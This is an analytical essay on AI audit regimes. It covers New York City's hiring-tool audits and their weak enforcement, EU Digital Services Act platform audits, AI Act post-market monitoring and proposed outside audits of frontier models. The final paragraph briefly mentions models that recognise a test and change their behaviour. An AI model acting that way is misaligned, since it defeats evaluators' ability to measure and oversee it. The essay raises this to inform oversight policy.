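In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 116 audits in 44 reports.

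At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This share is much higher than the nine low ratios out of 386, partly because it counts audits instead of individual ratios. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. The larger sample also covers another year. None of the low ratios came from comparing only men and women, so an audit law limited to sex would have missed all of them.

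Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. In the earlier hiring example, the impact ratio for women is 0.80. Suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women, the ratio would fall to 0.67 if the software rejected them all and rise to 1.22 if it selected them all.

Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit with the necessary figures and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumes all the unknown applicants belong to a single group, which is very unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages measure how many of the published ratios are too imprecise to rule out a value below 0.8, not how many tools have a ratio that low.

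Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data, and some auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function rather than with the tool. Random scores are on average the same for every group, so such an audit will tend to give a good result for any tool. Other audits used pooled data. Several employers posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to contain identical results, and readers couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from each employer. Employers often set different cut-off scores, so the same tool can have different effects at different employers.

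Auditors calculated the impact ratio inconsistently, although the city's rule specified its formula. Under that formula no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A company that wants to compare these ratios automatically has to settle such details first.

The audits are also a poor record of change over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have broken the law or stopped using the tool. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old address, which erased the previous one. Even a reader who has both years' reports usually can't tell whether the software became fairer. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, and without version numbers, readers couldn't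 tell whether a ratio changed because the tool did.

Some auditors and vendors drew much stronger conclusions than this evidence supports. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but job seekers will rarely know enough to file one. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025.

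In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never reached the Department. The Department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. No hearing has tested those cases, but the difference is too large to explain by a few borderline judgments. The Department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

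The Department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has also gained more money, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their hiring tools before the Department contacts them. Law firms benefit when clients worry about enforcement, so this advice is only weak evidence that enforcement has improved.

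New York City's audit requirements seem not to have changed. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official page on the law, still describes the original ones. The New York City Council has instead ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, through Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*.

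### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the law. The audit covers many obligations, from handling users' complaints to limiting "systemic risks" such as harm to elections. The auditor must recommend changes if its opinion isn't positive, and the company must publish the report in either case.

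Of the 19 Digital Services Act audit reports from 2024, all but Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation obligations, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. A negative conclusion may concern a single obligation, so these counts don't show how badly the platforms did.

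#### Where the auditors declined to judge

Holznagel (2025) read most of the first-round reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found them unambitious. The accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on systemic risks and the protection of minors. EY said the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence that EY lacked. KPMG skipped six provisions for TikTok.

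EY, which audited Facebook, did not assess the obligations that the Commission was investigating. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that permits this omission. EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access wasn't the obstacle. As a result, the obligations most in doubt got no independent assessment. FTI Consulting, however, audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission was also investigating X, and reported that it had seen no evidence that they were "robust and effective".

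The auditors also avoided judging the algorithms that choose what users see. In its audit of YouTube, EY compared the recommender systems' documentation and code with YouTube's public description and confirmed that the main parameters matched. But it expressed no opinion on their design, operation or monitoring. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. A recommender system that matched its description could therefore harm teenagers without affecting the audit's result.

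#### Benchmarks written by the platforms

An auditor can't test whether a platform acts in a "timely" manner without deciding how long that is. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Where Meta had a definition, EY cited it. Meta considers 72 hours "timely" for deciding users' complaints. It starts penalizing users who "frequently" post illegal content at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block in the country concerned.

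The audited company itself chose the number seven, though it may be a reasonable number. In the housing ads settlement, the government at least had to agree to Meta's targets. Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves and accept that they will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. That would make audits more demanding but harder to compare between platforms. Automating the audits would also be risky until a regulator or court had settled the auditors' disagreements.

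Auditors who don't interpret the law themselves can miss problems that ordinary users encounter. The DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't save users' choice of this feed, so users had to select it again. The auditor did not flag this because it had not considered whether the law requires the choice to be saved.

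Setting benchmarks is particularly hard for systemic risks. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing risks as different as illegal content, effects on elections and gender-based violence, which no single metric could cover. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audits of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant difficulties in verifying even simpler figures, such as the transparency data that platforms publish about themselves.

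#### Choosing one's own auditor

After a critical audit, X hired a different firm, BDO, for the next round, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Companies change auditors for many reasons, and the new auditor isn't necessarily more lenient. But other audit firms can see that the firm with the toughest report lost the client, and as long as platforms choose and pay their auditors, that gives firms a reason to be careful about criticizing them.

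Some observers are more positive about the audits. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* called the first round a step forward, because no law had required such assessments before. The reports are also useful whatever the auditor's verdict. Holznagel learned Facebook's thresholds from them, and a regulator who thinks seven violations is too many can now challenge that number.

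### Effects on fairness and harm

Both laws have produced a lot of new published information. None of these studies isolates the effect of an audit law on fairness or harm. Wright and colleagues say they can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

The average published impact ratio can rise without any change in hiring. Suppose ten employers publish audits, five with a ratio of 0.9 and five with 0.7. If the five with the lower ratio stop publishing, the average rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

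A proper test of the law's effect would need selection rates from before and after July 2023, including those of employers that never published an audit. It could compare New York City employers with customers of the same vendors in other cities. If ratios rose only in New York, the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to check whether employers had changed the tools or, like the company that replied to Wright and colleagues, stopped using them in the city.

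The effect of the DSA's audits is even harder to isolate, because the platforms also face new rules, Commission investigations and possible fines. The best evidence that obligations can change a system comes from Meta's housing ads, where binding targets accompanied a measurable fall in disparity. New York's law requires a similar metric but sets no target.

### The EU's duty to keep monitoring

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to continuous measurement. It applies to companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software, and put them on the market. These companies, which the Act calls providers, must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks and use it to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from organisations that use the AI system or from other sources.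 The provider must be able to evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Article doesn't specify a fairness metric, a sample size, a frequency or a tolerance. A vendor of hiring software might calculate impact ratios every night, or read complaints every three months and argue that this is proportionate. Much therefore depends on the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing, since companies that follow officially recognised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the plan, but in November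 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with guidance.

The duty has no track record yet. Under the 2026 amendments, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

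Even a very good Article 72 system would be monitoring, not auditing, because the provider measures its own product. The Article doesn't require near real-time checks or an auditor who receives the exceptions. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, who can also demand documentation, but a slowly widening gap between men and women might never look like an incident. For most Annex III uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance before selling the system.

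Article 72 has one advantage over New York's Local Law 144 in that it puts its obligations on the company that can fix the software, rather than on employers, most of whom rent software they can't inspect or change. The drawback is that employers have the hiring results, so a vendor that wants to measure fairness will need its customers to share them, along with applicants' demographic data.

### Outside assessment of frontier models

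In 2026, US states began to pass audit laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes three approaches:

- Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.
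- California is setting up working groups to write standards for auditors, and a state registry. Unregistered people and companies may not offer or conduct AI audits.
- Virginia has ordered a study of how the state could license auditors.

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that gave advice or testimony on some of these bills, compares AI auditors with financial auditors, which have a reputation to lose. Its example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen's collapse shows that a failed audit can destroy an auditor, but that risk did not stop the firm from approving Enron's accounts.

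In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside AI laboratories. These evaluators could examine models before release, track changes between versions and compare a company's public statements with its internal logs. A yearly auditor would see much less, and an outsider with access only to the public product would see less still. Placing evaluators inside laboratories would probably be the closest thing to an independent continuous audit of a frontier model, if they had access to the systems in use as well as to new models.

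The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise and points of view that a company lacks. Anthropic's control over its own behavioural audit illustrates the need for outside assessment.

Outside evaluators may still depend on the company they evaluate. If it pays them, picks them or can withdraw their access, they have the same reasons for caution as the platforms' auditors. Evaluators who spend years in one laboratory may also come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. A regulator could remove some of this pressure by paying evaluators from a levy on developers, assigning them and rotating them between companies, but rotated evaluators would know less about each company's systems.

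Critics also worry about a different kind of capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic or OpenAI can afford expensive audits more easily than a small competitor can. A law can limit this effect by covering only the largest developers, but it would still matter who writes the standards. If Illinois auditors check only whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer will in effect choose the benchmark, as Meta did under the DSA.

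Evaluation methods are the hardest part of auditing to fix by legislation. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and adds that there is little agreement about the main risks. Evaluation is even harder when models recognise a test and change their behaviour. An evaluator inside the laboratory could look for signs of this in the model's internal activity, but outsiders usually can't. California can require auditors to register and follow a standard procedure, but their results will still be wrong if the procedure relies on a test that doesn't work.
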